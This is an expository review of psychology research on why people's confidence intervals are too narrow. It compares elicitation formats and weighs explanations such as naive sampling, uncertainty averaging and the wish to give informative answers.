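Participants predicted the results of American football and basketball games, or the share of other respondents who preferred, say, pizza to pasta. Some also used sliders to give a probability for each of a set of bins covering every possible outcome. Others gave a 90 percent interval in the range format, and the rest did neither. Everyone then answered the same questions about their best guess, such as how likely it was to be within 5 points of the truth, so the width of the bins could not affect the comparison.

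People were already overconfident. In the second study, they thought their guesses had a 60 percent chance of being within 5 points of a team's score, but only 38 percent were. Building a distribution raised this estimated chance by about 4 percentage points compared with doing neither task, and by about 5 in the two basketball studies. The effects were small and weren't significant in every study, but almost all of the 46 comparisons for individual questions went in the same direction, and the few exceptions, all from one study, were too small to be meaningful. In the third study, it made no difference whether people made their best guess before or after building the distribution, so they weren't just defending a number they had already given.

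Hu and Simmons traced the effect to assigning probabilities. People's confidence stayed about the same in both basketball studies when they only ticked the ranges that might contain the answer, but it rose when they also gave each ticked range a probability. Most people put a large share of the probability on the ranges closest to their guess, and seeing this seems to have convinced them that they were right.

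But in most of the studies where they could compare the two formats, Hu and Simmons also replicated the earlier finding that distributions lead to wider 90 percent intervals than the range format does. A person can become surer of a guess while their interval gets wider. For instance, someone who predicts that a team will score 24 points might put 75 percent on scores from 19 to 30 and a few percent on each of several ranges further out. Having so much of the probability near 24 is reassuring, but the 90 percent interval has to include some of the outer ranges, so it runs from about 15 to 35. The same person might have said 20 to 30 if asked for a range.

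Hu and Simmons suspect that people put probability on outlying bins because the bins are there, without believing in those outcomes. Consistent with this, more than 60 percent of the people who first ticked the ranges they thought possible later gave some probability to ranges they had left unticked. But a person might also leave a range unticked because it seems far-fetched, then sensibly give it, say, 2 percent when asked for a number.

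The disagreement matters less if the only goal is intervals that contain the truth more often, because the binned format produces them whatever participants privately believe. The format is a poor choice for making people less sure of themselves. It is also doubtful that its effect carries over to later intervals, because Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this in a cleaner test. Their participants were members of the public recruited online, so experts might react differently.

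Hu and Simmons also doubt that the width of an interval is a good measure of how sure a person is. In the football study, participants could bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess being within 5 points. Those who gave narrower 90 percent intervals were hardly more willing to bet. The correlation between width and betting was −0.05 for the range format and −0.11 for intervals worked out from the bins. Direct ratings of confidence predicted the bets better, with a correlation of 0.28, but they had an advantage because they were about the same 5-point margin as the bet.

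### How much does the percentage matter?

A 90 percent interval should be wider than a 50 percent interval, about 2.4 times as wide if the person's spread of belief is bell-shaped. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people's intervals stay about the same width over a wide range of requested percentages, and also when the instructions express the confidence in words. This agrees with the Harvard results, where asking for more extreme quantiles hardly reduced the number of misses.

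Overprecision depends heavily on the percentage the researcher chooses. Someone who gives the same intervals whatever the percentage, and is right 60 percent of the time, will look overconfident at 90 percent but underconfident at 50 percent. Mandel and colleagues report that Budescu and Du (2007) found a pattern of this kind, in which 90 percent intervals were too narrow, 70 percent intervals were well calibrated and 50 percent intervals were too wide. People who pay little attention to the number will be calibrated at whichever percentage matches their usual hit rate, so good calibration at 70 percent doesn't show that people understand 70 percent better than 90 percent.

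People seem to know that something is wrong with their 90 percent intervals. Teigen and Jørgensen asked participants for 90 percent intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, then asked how likely these intervals were to contain the true value. People gave figures as low as 50 percent.

The percentage also affects people who read intervals, in a different way. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 200 students the average annual rainfall of four invented towns, each with an interval for future years. One town's rainfall had a 95 percent chance of being within 12 inches of its average, and the other towns had 90, 75 and 60 percent intervals. The intervals differed in width, but all implied nearly the same bell-shaped distribution, with a 68 percent chance of rainfall within 6 inches of the average.

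Students judged such chances fairly accurately when shown the 60 and 75 percent intervals. When shown the 95 percent interval, they put the chance of being within 6 inches at only about 58 percent. Many answered as if every amount of rain inside the interval were equally likely. Of the 194 students with usable answers, 94 gave answers that best fit this flat distribution when they saw the 95 percent interval, compared with 32 when they saw the 60 percent interval.

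Students who did better on a short mathematics test made smaller errors overall, but they were also more likely to treat the distribution as flat. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that mathematically minded people scale the probability in proportion to the width when intuition fails. They recommend 75 percent intervals for communicating uncertainty to the public. The students were reading accurate intervals about rainfall and inferred too much uncertainty, whereas people who produce their own intervals usually express too little. The result therefore doesn't mean that people would produce better intervals at 75 percent.

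### Bounds first, confidence afterwards

If people choose much the same bounds whatever the percentage, it makes sense to let them choose the bounds and then ask for the percentage. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step procedure, which is based on this idea, in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The experts named a realistic lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and then said how confident they were that the truth lay between the bounds.

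Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies. In two, 21 and 24 public health specialists predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Combining the studies, they estimated that 80 percent intervals contained the truth 68 percent of the time. They call this a substantial improvement on previous research, but the earlier studies used other people and other questions. In two of the studies, they compared the four-step procedure with one in which the researchers set the confidence level and asked for two bounds and a best guess. The experts were less overconfident with four steps, by about 0.6 standard deviations. With so few experts, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than one standard deviation.

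Experts who choose their own percentages will choose different ones, so an analyst has to convert the intervals to a common level before comparing them. The usual method is to stretch or shrink each side of the interval in proportion. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper bounds, C is the expert's confidence and S is the level the analyst wants, the new bounds are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

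upper = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an ecologist guesses that a reef has 100 sea urchins and is 60 percent confident that the true number is between 60 and 160. To get an 80 percent interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the guess to each bound by 80/60, so the bounds become about 47 and 180.

The formula is only a convenience. If a person's belief is bell-shaped, going from 60 to 80 percent confidence requires an interval about 1.5 times as wide, but the formula makes it only 1.33 times as wide. The converted interval would then hold about 74 percent of the person's probability, and the person would look overprecise partly because of the arithmetic. The error is small when the original confidence is close to the target. At 75 percent, the converted interval holds about 78 percent.

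Mandel and colleagues used this conversion in three experiments with members of the public, who each gave all four answers for 18 percentages. One question asked what share of an adult's bones are in the head. Others were about the people taking the survey, such as how many had petted a cat in the last three days, so nobody could look up the answers. On average, people were about 74 percent confident in their bounds. After conversion to 80 percent, their intervals contained the truth 65, 67 and 62 percent of the time in the three experiments. The conversion can't explain much of the shortfall from 80 percent. People using the four-step procedure were still clearly overprecise, and because no group used the range format, the experiments don't show whether the procedure helped.

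The main purpose of these experiments was to test another supposed benefit, that people make a better best guess after thinking about extremes. Several procedures for consulting experts put the bounds before the best guess for this reason. Half of the participants gave their best guess first and half gave it last. Guesses given last were closer to the truth by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points, when the typical error was more than 20. Only one of nine separate tests showed a significant effect. When Mandel and colleagues pooled the three experiments, they found a small benefit of 0.285 standard deviations, which was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

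The design may have hidden some of the benefit, because even the people who guessed first had already built intervals for earlier questions and may have got into the habit of thinking about extremes. But Hu and Simmons found no sign of the benefit among more than 1,800 people. In their third study, guesses were slightly more accurate when they came before the interval or distribution, and Hu and Simmons concluded that giving either one first did not improve accuracy. If the benefit exists, it is too small to justify three extra questions for someone who only wants a best guess.

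Mandel and colleagues also found no effect of the order on the intervals' width, confidence or hit rate. There were reasons to expect an effect in either direction. People who write down a best guess first might stay too close to it when setting their bounds, but Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, had found that writing down a guess first made people less overprecise.

A more unusual approach avoids asking for numbers. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a program in which people make repeated relative judgments, and the program works out which values are consistent with them. In four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence and made best guesses more accurate, compared with eight methods in which people estimated values directly. The method needs special software and takes people longer, so it is hard to use in an ordinary questionnaire.

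### Choosing a format for a questionnaire

For most questionnaires, the two-point format is the best default. It takes one more question than the range format and gave a much higher hit rate in Soll and Klayman's direct comparison, although the Pittsburgh forecasts show that the gain isn't guaranteed. It also makes clear which 80 percent interval the person means, because the two questions define an equal-tailed one. If the researcher also needs a best guess, asking for the median provides one and may help the interval a little. Asking for the bounds first makes sense because it adds no extra work.

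The binned format suits quantities with natural limits, such as a year or a percentage, and people who have time to fill it in on a computer. It also shows which values inside the interval a person thinks most likely. Researchers should use bins much narrower than the intervals they expect, and read off quantiles if they need equal-tailed intervals. If a quantity has no natural limits, the bins should extend well past any value the researcher considers plausible. Haran and colleagues describe an online calculator from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac that asked home buyers how fast their house would rise in value and rejected any figure below zero. House prices then fell by as much as 12 percent a year on average.

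The four-step procedure is reasonable for a small panel of experts, especially when they object to a confidence level someone else chose. The researcher should keep the original bounds and confidence along with the converted interval, because another analyst may prefer a different conversion.

It is better to ask for 80 percent intervals than 98 percent intervals. On a short quiz at 98 percent, even a calibrated judge will usually miss nothing, so the result is weak evidence of whether a judge is too cautious. Raising the percentage also doesn't reliably produce wider intervals.

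The software should also check that the answers make sense. In the first two experiments by Mandel and colleagues, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or inconsistent, for example with a best guess outside the bounds. The figure fell to 11 percent in the third experiment, after the researchers moved the task to the start of the survey, added reminders about the order of the bounds and screened participants more strictly.

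A fair comparison of hit rates, whether between two groups or before and after a training course, requires the same format throughout. A course that tested people with the range format at the start and the two-point format at the end could show a gain of 18 points without having taught them anything.

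## Why are people's intervals too narrow?

Some of the misses come from random error. Soll and Klayman (2004) point out that errors in setting the bounds lower the hit rate even when they cancel out on average. Suppose someone's 80 percent interval for the date of a historical event should be 1800 to 1840. Moving each bound in by 5 years lowers the chance that the interval contains the true date to 66 percent, while moving each bound out by 5 years raises it only to 89 percent. A person who makes both errors equally often gives intervals of the right average width but has a hit rate of about 78 percent.

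The loss is larger than the gain because the true date is more likely to be near the middle, so the years just inside a bound are more probable than the years just outside it. Putting the interval in the wrong place also lowers the chance that it contains the true date. If both bounds move 5 years later, to 1805 and 1845, the chance again drops to about 78 percent.

Slips of this size lower the hit rate only a little. Slips of 10 years inward or outward would lower it to 71 percent, and it would still be about 49 percent if half the intervals shrank to a single year and the other half doubled in width. In the range format, people's 80 percent intervals contained the truth only 39 percent of the time, so noise alone could explain the result only if widths were wildly erratic.

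### Separating bias from noise

Soll and Klayman therefore looked for a measure of width that random slips would not distort. An interval implies how far off its owner expects to be. If belief is bell-shaped, the average distance between the centre of an 80 percent interval and the true value should be about 0.31 times the interval's width. An interval from 1800 to 1840 thus implies an average error of about 12 years. The researcher averages these implied errors over many questions and divides by the average error people actually made:

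ratio = average error implied by the intervals / average error actually made.

If the centres were off by 25 years on average, the ratio would be about 0.5, and the intervals would be half as wide as calibration requires. Random errors in width mostly cancel out, since an interval that is 10 years too wide offsets one that is 10 years too narrow.

The ratio was about 0.47 for the range format, 0.68 for the two-point format and 0.96 for the three-point format. The middle column of the table gives the hit rate that 80 percent intervals would have if their only fault were being too narrow by this ratio, assuming bell-shaped errors. The last column repeats the hit rates from Soll and Klayman's first two experiments.

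| Format | Ratio | Hit rate expected from the ratio alone | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.47 | 45 percent | 39 percent |
| Two-point | 0.68 | 62 percent | 57 percent |
| Three-point | 0.96 | 78 percent | 66 percent |

In the range format, bias accounts for about 35 points of the 41-point shortfall, and noise for at most about 6. In the three-point format, bias nearly disappears, and noise could explain most of the remaining shortfall.

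These figures assume a shape for each person's belief, because two bounds don't determine one. When nobody asked for a median, they also use the midpoint of the interval as the best guess, which works badly for skewed quantities. A few enormous errors can inflate the average actual error and make everyone's intervals look narrower than they were. The three-point figure is the least reliable, since that format did less well when Soll and Klayman tested it directly against the two-point format. But no reasonable choice of shape would raise 0.47 to 1, so people answering in the range format need to give much wider intervals, and more care alone would not be enough.

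### Do people stay too close to a best guess?

The classic explanation, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in the 1970s, is anchoring. A person asked for the length of the Nile first thinks of one figure, say 6,000 kilometres, then adjusts it down for a lower bound and up for an upper bound. The person stops too soon in both directions, so the interval is too narrow.

If the anchoring explanation is right, making people write down a best guess first should strengthen the anchor and narrow the interval. Experiments have not found this, and Block and Harper found the opposite.

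Anchoring may affect some answers, but it doesn't explain the main pattern. Everyone may think of a best guess, whether or not a researcher asks for it, in which case the experiments compared one anchored group with another. But that silent guess should be just as strong in the range format as in the two-point format, and the ratios for the two are very different. The format that makes people state a middle value also has the least bias.

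### A handful of remembered examples

A different explanation starts from what people can remember. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of someone who doesn't know the population of Burma. The person recalls that Burma is in Asia and thinks of a few Asian countries whose populations they do know. Their 50 percent interval is the range that covers the middle half of those populations.

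This procedure doesn't favour one answer over another. The person remembers and describes the examples correctly. Their only mistake is to assume that all Asian countries vary in the same way as the few that came to mind, which is why the account is called naive sampling.

Small samples make the interval too narrow for two reasons. They usually leave out the extremes, so they are less spread out than the population, and their middle is usually some way from the population's middle. Hansson and colleagues calculated the effect for four remembered examples from a bell-shaped population. An interval meant to cover 50 percent of the population covers only 39 percent if the sample is centred correctly, and 34 percent if the usual error in its position is included.

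The effect is easy to derive for an interval that someone thinks is certain to contain the truth. Suppose that the person recalls n countries and gives the lowest and highest of their populations as the bounds. Burma is one more country from the same continent, so it is equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 are ranked by population. It falls outside the interval only if it ranks first or last, which has probability 2/(n + 1). The hit rate is therefore

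(n − 1) / (n + 1).

An interval based on three remembered countries contains the truth 50 percent of the time, and one based on seven does so 75 percent of the time. Hansson and colleagues also found 50 percent for three countries in a simulation using United Nations figures for 188 countries. When Alpert and Raiffa's students gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, their intervals contained the truth 53 percent of the time, about what three or four remembered examples would produce.

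### Judging an interval instead of producing one

Naive sampling also predicts that people will be severely overconfident when they produce intervals but barely overconfident when they judge how likely a given interval is to contain the truth, even if they rely on the same few memories. Suppose someone has to say how likely it is that Burma's population lies between 25 and 60 million. They recall four Asian countries, find that one of them falls in that range, and answer 25 percent. This answer may be well off, but the share of a random sample that falls in a fixed range is right on average, so errors in either direction should roughly cancel out over many questions.

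Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 students. Half of them produced intervals for the populations of randomly drawn countries, 40 at each of the 50, 75 and 100 percent confidence levels. Each of the other students saw one producer's 120 intervals and judged the probability that each was correct. These judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the producers. The judges then produced intervals for the same countries and were about as overconfident as the first group. Knowledge and skill can't explain the difference, since the same people did better at judging intervals than at producing them. The later experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* showed the same pattern.

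The model predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges, but they were overconfident by 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this happened because the judges often recalled the same countries as the producers. If China, India and Japan come to everyone's mind first, a judge will also think that an interval based on those three probably contains the true value. If judges and producers had identical memories, judging would have no advantage.

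This could also help explain Teigen and Jørgensen's finding that people who give a 90 percent interval may put its chance of being right as low as 50 percent. Someone who recalls new examples when judging the interval will notice that some fall outside it.

Hansson and colleagues suggest that a homeowner who wants a banker's view of next year's interest rate should name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall within it. If the banker produces the range, it will probably be too narrow.

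### Why doesn't expertise help more?

Hansson and colleagues thought their account fitted evidence that experts are often better calibrated, since experts presumably have more examples to draw on. But in McKenzie and colleagues' study, technology professionals had almost the same hit rate as students on the percentage questions, even though they knew far more about their industry.

Later work on naive sampling may resolve this problem. In the formula above, n is the number of examples a person has in mind while answering, which may be far smaller than the number they have stored. Hansson's thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, proposes that short-term memory limits n. An expert might then recall four closely comparable companies where a novice recalls four loosely related ones. The expert's interval would be narrower and better centred but would miss the truth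 about as often, which is very close to what McKenzie and colleagues found.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found more direct evidence that people rely on small samples in four experiments on single best guesses. People sometimes guessed values that they knew, when asked, were the least likely to occur. Someone with a full picture of the distribution would be unlikely to do that. But if most values are either very low or very high, the average of a few remembered ones can easily fall in the middle, where there are few values. The results were predicted better by a model in which people retrieve a small sample, limited by short-term memory, when they need an answer than by one in which they have already summarized everything they have seen.

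Juslin, Winman and Hansson set out the account most fully in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), and newer theories have kept it. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains many kinds of judgment as the result of drawing a series of samples in the mind. It uses the same property of small samples to explain why people produce intervals that are too narrow but judge intervals well.

Naive sampling has more trouble explaining why people give wider intervals when asked for each bound separately. If a person draws one sample for the lower bound and a new sample of the same size for the upper bound, the interval should be as wide on average as when one sample serves for both. Yet Teigen and Jørgensen found wider intervals with separate questions, and Soll and Klayman's ratio rose from 0.47 to 0.68. The account needs an extra assumption, such as Soll and Klayman's idea that a question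 about the lower bound mainly brings low values to mind.

### Overlooking the ways to be wrong

*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) offers a more general theory, that people are too certain because they fail to consider all the ways they could be wrong. There are often too many to consider. Someone estimating how long a building project will take may allow for bad weather but not for a bankrupt supplier, a missing permit or a mistake in the drawings. Each may be unlikely, but together they add a lot of uncertainty.

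According to Moore, this explains why the format matters so much. The binned format, for instance, reminds people of values they would otherwise overlook. The theory is also meant to apply to artificial agents, since any system with limited information can make errors without detecting them.

If neglect is the cause, helping people think of ways they could be wrong should make them less certain. The evidence is mixed. Koriat and colleagues reduced overconfidence on two-choice questions by having people write down reasons for and against their answers, but Sieck (2007) notes that later researchers had trouble replicating the result. Direct evidence that people become overconfident by looking for support for their first answer was also scarce. The ten studies by Hu and Simmons are a more serious problem for this explanation, because going through every possible outcome usually made people surer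 of their best guess.

Moore could answer that a list of outcomes doesn't show how any of them might come about. For example, a row of sliders for a football team's score doesn't remind people that the quarterback might be injured. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can always claim that a format that failed to reduce overprecision left out the relevant reasons. Naive sampling is more specific. It describes one way people overlook possibilities and predicts how much overprecision this should cause.

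### When distributions are too wide

All these accounts assume that the belief behind a narrow interval is itself too narrow. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, tested this assumption with chance devices, for which the true distribution is known. One was a Galton board, in which a ball drops through staggered rows of pegs into one of several bins, usually one near the middle. Participants gave probabilities for the bins, and their distributions were too flat, with too little probability in the middle and too much at the edges.

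Although their distributions were wider than the real one, the same participants gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, meaning that they contained the outcome less often than they should have. Moore and colleagues thought this raised profound questions for research on overconfidence.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, resolve the puzzle by separating two sources of uncertainty. Outcomes vary (aleatory uncertainty), and people are also ignorant of how they vary (epistemic uncertainty). Someone who knows exactly how a Galton board behaves faces only aleatory uncertainty, but everyone else also has to allow for being wrong about where the balls tend to land.

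Take bus journeys as an example. Suppose that journey times on each route vary around the route's average with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and that a visitor's guesses at those averages are themselves off by a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the two are independent, their squares add, so the visitor's distribution for a single journey should have a standard deviation of

√(3² + 4²) = 5 minutes.

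If the visitor uses 3.5 minutes instead, the distribution is wider than the real one, but the 80 percent intervals contain the journey time only about 63 percent of the time. So both findings by Moore and colleagues can be true of the same person.

Soll and colleagues illustrate the same thing with an imaginary judge who estimates finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon. The judge assigns a 38 percent probability to times between five and six hours and divides the rest among four other ranges. The real times were much more concentrated, with 57.6 percent of runners taking between three and four hours. Only 7.8 percent took between five and six hours, so the judge is far too confident in that range, even though the judge's distribution is flatter than the real one.

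Overprecision can disappear in a game of pure chance, where ignorance isn't a factor. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people gave 50 percent intervals for a random number equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The intervals were slightly too wide, containing the number 54.6 percent of the time. The hit rate was 46.6 percent on political questions and 42.0 percent on a question about people's own performance. The lower rates could come from people's ignorance about these questions or from motivated reasoning, meaning that people believe what they would like to be true, and this comparison can't separate the two causes. *The Fake News Effect* attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, and partisans did have lower hit rates than moderates.

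### Do people ignore their ignorance?

Soll and colleagues considered three possible reasons why people's distributions are too narrow. People might think that the world varies less than it does, they might overrate their knowledge of how it varies, or they might recognize their ignorance but fail to widen their distributions enough. In the first experiment, 594 people used sliders to give probabilities for quantities such as the commute of a randomly chosen worker in a randomly chosen American city.

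The researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how concentrated each distribution was. It is 0 if every bin has the same probability and 1 if a single bin has all of it. They compared this figure with the concentration of the real distribution and with the concentration that the person's ranking of the bins would justify, given the real frequencies. The table shows the averages for people who got no extra information.

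| Quantity | People's distributions | Real distributions | Justified by people's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting times | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Home prices | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Household incomes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Daily high temperatures | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In every row of the table, people's distributions were too concentrated given what they knew. Compared with the real distributions, they were clearly too spread out only for temperatures. The excess width that Moore and colleagues found is therefore not a general rule, as Soll and colleagues say, although they had expected to find it again. On average, people judged how much the world varies roughly correctly, which is evidence against the idea that they underestimate it.

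The researchers told some participants the median of the real distribution, such as the median commuting time in the city. These people placed their distributions more accurately but concentrated them no more than the other participants did (0.43 against 0.44). They were less overprecise only because they knew more. In a second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers made the change in knowledge obvious. They told one group the most common bin for each of three questions, then said the group would get no such help with the next three. Losing the help had no measurable effect on how widely people in this group spread their probability.

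A third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a short mathematics test, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. One group estimated what percentage of a city's workers had commuting times in the most common of five ranges, whichever range that was. The other group chose the range they thought was most common and gave the probability that a random worker would fall in it. Anyone unsure which range is most common should give a lower number for the second question than for the first, because they might choose the wrong range.

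Over all topics, people's average answer for the most common range was 42 percent, close to the true figure of 41 percent. They gave an average of 41 percent for the range they chose, but the true figure was only 28 percent. So people judged the world's variation well but overestimated their own chances of being right by 13 points.

These averages combine opposite results from unsure and confident people. The researchers asked some participants how confident they were that they could pick the most common range. Those who were not at all confident gave probabilities about 14 points lower than similarly unsure people gave for the most common range, as they should. But those who were extremely confident gave probabilities about 15 points higher than similarly confident people gave for the most common range, which makes no sense. If 40 percent of workers fall in the most common range, someone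 who knows for certain which range it is should say 40 percent.

Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. In the bus example, averaging 3 and 4 minutes gives the visitor's 3.5. For someone who knows a route's average exactly, averaging 3 and 0 gives 1.5 minutes, half the actual variation in journey times. Averaging can therefore make people's distributions too wide when they feel ignorant and too narrow when they feel knowledgeable. It would also explain the finding in *Wide of the mark* that experience with the chance devices narrowed people's overly wide distributions.

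The evidence for averaging relies on people's own reports of their confidence, which the researchers didn't control, so other differences between confident and unconfident people may have contributed. The bonuses were also small, with a mean of 87 cents in the third experiment.

### Which explanation fits best?

For questions about fixed facts, such as the length of the Nile, naive sampling is the best-supported explanation. It predicted in advance that people would be much better at judging intervals than at producing them, and it explains why extra knowledge can make intervals narrower without making them more reliable. People probably also search their memory selectively, which would explain why asking for each bound separately improves their intervals.

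Averaging helps explain narrow intervals for quantities that vary, such as journey times, sales and temperatures. It explains less about intervals for the length of the Nile, which has only one value, unless people treat the Nile as a random long river. Soll and colleagues think that averaging combines with a tendency to overrate one's knowledge. Moore's theory describes that tendency well but doesn't yet predict its size.

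Overprecision also appears when people give single estimates instead of intervals, as Mannes and Moore (2013) found in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*. They varied the penalties for guessing too high and too low. If the penalty per unit is four times as large for guessing too high as for guessing too low, the best answer is the person's 20 percent quantile, which should be further below their best guess the less they know. People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by less than their actual knowledge warranted. Small samples could also produce this error, since their quantiles lie too close to the middle. A wish to give a listener a usefully narrow range explains it less easily, because these people were giving a single number and had a reason to protect themselves against error.

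## Do people narrow their intervals to be informative?

People may also give narrow intervals because wide ones don't help the listener. An estimate that the drive to the airport takes "20 minutes to 3 hours" is almost certainly right, but it won't help you decide when to leave. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) proposed that people trade accuracy against informativeness. If so, the intervals they give researchers may understate their uncertainty.

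Yaniv and Foster first studied how listeners judge estimates. They told participants that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140 to 150" or "50 to 300". Ninety percent preferred "140 to 150", although only the wider interval contains the true number. For the air distance from Chicago to New York, which is 713 miles, 90 percent preferred "730 to 780 miles" to "700 to 1,500 miles".

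The air-distance result is weaker evidence. The midpoint of the narrow range is 42 miles from the truth and that of the wide range is 387 miles from it, so people may have preferred the narrow range because it was closer. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) similarly say in *The boundary effect* that the unpopular ranges were misleading as well as wide. In the United Nations question, the two midpoints, 145 and 175, are almost equally far from the true answer, 159, so closeness can hardly explain so strong a preference.

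Speakers have good reason to be informative. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as the conversation requires. They add that listeners can tell at once whether a forecast is informative, but learn only later, if ever, whether it was accurate. According to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), people rely more on more precise statements, unless they doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate.

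The conflict between being accurate and being informative is sharpest for people who know little, because any range they could honestly defend would be too wide to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence, even though they were free to choose how precise to be. People could avoid the conflict when they were allowed to answer "don't know". Yaniv and Foster's later participants had no such option on most questions, other than marking the entire range of possible answers.

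### An error measured in widths

A miss by 29 countries is worse for someone who claimed to know the number almost exactly. Yaniv and Foster therefore divide the error by the width:

normalised error = (true value − midpoint) / width.

The normalised error is the distance between the correct answer and the interval's midpoint, or the person's best guess if they named one, divided by the interval's width. If someone estimates that the United Nations has "120 to 140" members and the correct answer is 159, the midpoint is 130 and the width is 20, so the normalised error is (159 − 130)/20 = 1.45. For "130 to 132" it is (159 − 131)/2 = 14. The two midpoints are wrong by about the same number of countries, but the second error is nearly ten times as large relative to the interval's width.

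An interval contains the true value when its normalised error, measured from the midpoint, is between −0.5 and 0.5. Widening an interval around the same midpoint brings this error closer to zero but makes the interval less informative. The estimate "140 to 150" has a normalised error of 1.4, so it misses the true value, while "50 to 300" has an error of −0.06 and contains it. Most respondents still preferred "140 to 150", accepting the loss of accuracy for an interval one twenty-fifth as wide.

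### Forty-two questions asked in three ways

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster studied the people who produce the estimates. They used 42 general-knowledge questions about topics such as the height of Mount Everest and the date of the first transatlantic flight.

One group of 44 students answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Each question came with several scales, divided into steps of different sizes, such as centuries, decades and single years. The students picked a scale and marked one step on it. A second group of 43 people gave 95 percent intervals and were told that only 5 percent of their answers could be wrong. A third group of 44 gave a best guess and a "plus or minus" error.

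| Method | Hit rate | Typical width | Typical normalised error, ignoring sign | Correlation of width with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual answer on a scale | 55 percent | 11.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 95 percent interval | 43 percent | 13.2 | 1.08 | 0.76 |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 45 percent | 12.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first group's hit rate is inflated because the coarsest scale had only one step, which covered every possible answer. Without the answers marked on that scale, the hit rate falls to 46 percent. The differences in interval width were not statistically significant.

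People who had to be right 95 percent of the time gave intervals about as wide as people who imagined chatting to a friend. Yaniv and Foster take this as a sign that the wish to be informative is powerful. But the result also counts against the idea that people adjust their intervals to suit the listener. A researcher who asks for 95 percent has made it clear that accuracy matters more than usual, and a cooperative speaker should respond with a wider range. If people narrowed their intervals to be informative, they did so out of fixed habit, whatever the listener asked for.

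The correlations suggest that people know which of their answers are less accurate. Their intervals tended to be wider when their errors were larger, even though far too few of the intervals contained the truth. Some of this correlation would arise even without such knowledge, because the questions involved quantities of very different sizes. Someone who always allowed 10 percent either side of a guess would give wide intervals for large numbers, where errors are also large.

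The students' choice of scale is better evidence. When they chose the finest scale, they were right 56 percent of the time. If they had put their best guess on that scale for every question, they would have been right only 5 percent of the time. They evidently gave precise answers only when they knew something about the question, and used coarser scales otherwise. As a result, they were right between 37 and 56 percent of the time on every scale except the coarsest.

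Yaniv and Foster therefore recommend reading an interval as a prediction of the size of the error. About 80 percent of the casual group's answers had a normalised error between −1.5 and 1.5. If someone dates an event to "the 1920s", the true date is probably within 15 years of 1925 and very unlikely to be a century away.

### How much wider would the intervals have to be?

For each person in the 95 percent group, Yaniv and Foster calculated how many times as wide all of that person's intervals would have to be for 95 percent of them to contain the truth. The smallest factor was 5, and the median was 17. If someone estimates the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million, making the interval 5 times as wide stretches it to 80 to 380 million, and making it 17 times as wide stretches it to zero to 740 million.

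These factors depend on each person's few worst answers. With 42 questions, a 95 percent hit rate allows only two misses, so the intervals must be widened until they contain the truth for all but the two worst answers. A factor of 17 means that the third-worst answer was about eight and a half interval widths from the truth. If the errors had followed a bell curve, making the intervals about 3.5 times as wide would have raised the hit rate from 43 to 95 percent.

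Students in class demonstrations often complain that such wide intervals would be worthless. The complaint is fair for 95 percent intervals on a trivia quiz, but less convincing for lower percentages. In the casual group, intervals three times as wide would have contained the truth about 80 percent of the time. An answer of "the 1920s" would become "1910 to 1940", which is still informative.

### A calibrated person who offers a guess

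The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern develop the idea. In their version, people's beliefs can be perfectly calibrated, but when asked for a 90 percent interval, they give a guess instead. A good guess balances its chance of being true against how much it rules out.

Their example is an election in which Joe has a 45 percent chance of winning, Don 35 percent and Ron 20 percent. Asked what will happen, most people would find "Joe will win" a natural answer, although it is probably false. "Joe or Don will win" is safer but rules out only one of the three outcomes. The model gives a false guess no value, and gives a true guess more value the more it rules out:

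expected value = P × J^s.

Here P is the probability that the guess is true, s is the share of possible answers it rules out, and J measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. At J = 1, only truth matters. "Joe" has an expected value of 0.45 × J^(2/3) and "Joe or Don" has 0.80 × J^(1/3), so "Joe" is the better guess once J is above about 6. Unlike Yaniv and Foster's measure, which can favour a narrow interval that the speaker knows to be wrong, this one never favours a guess known to be wrong.

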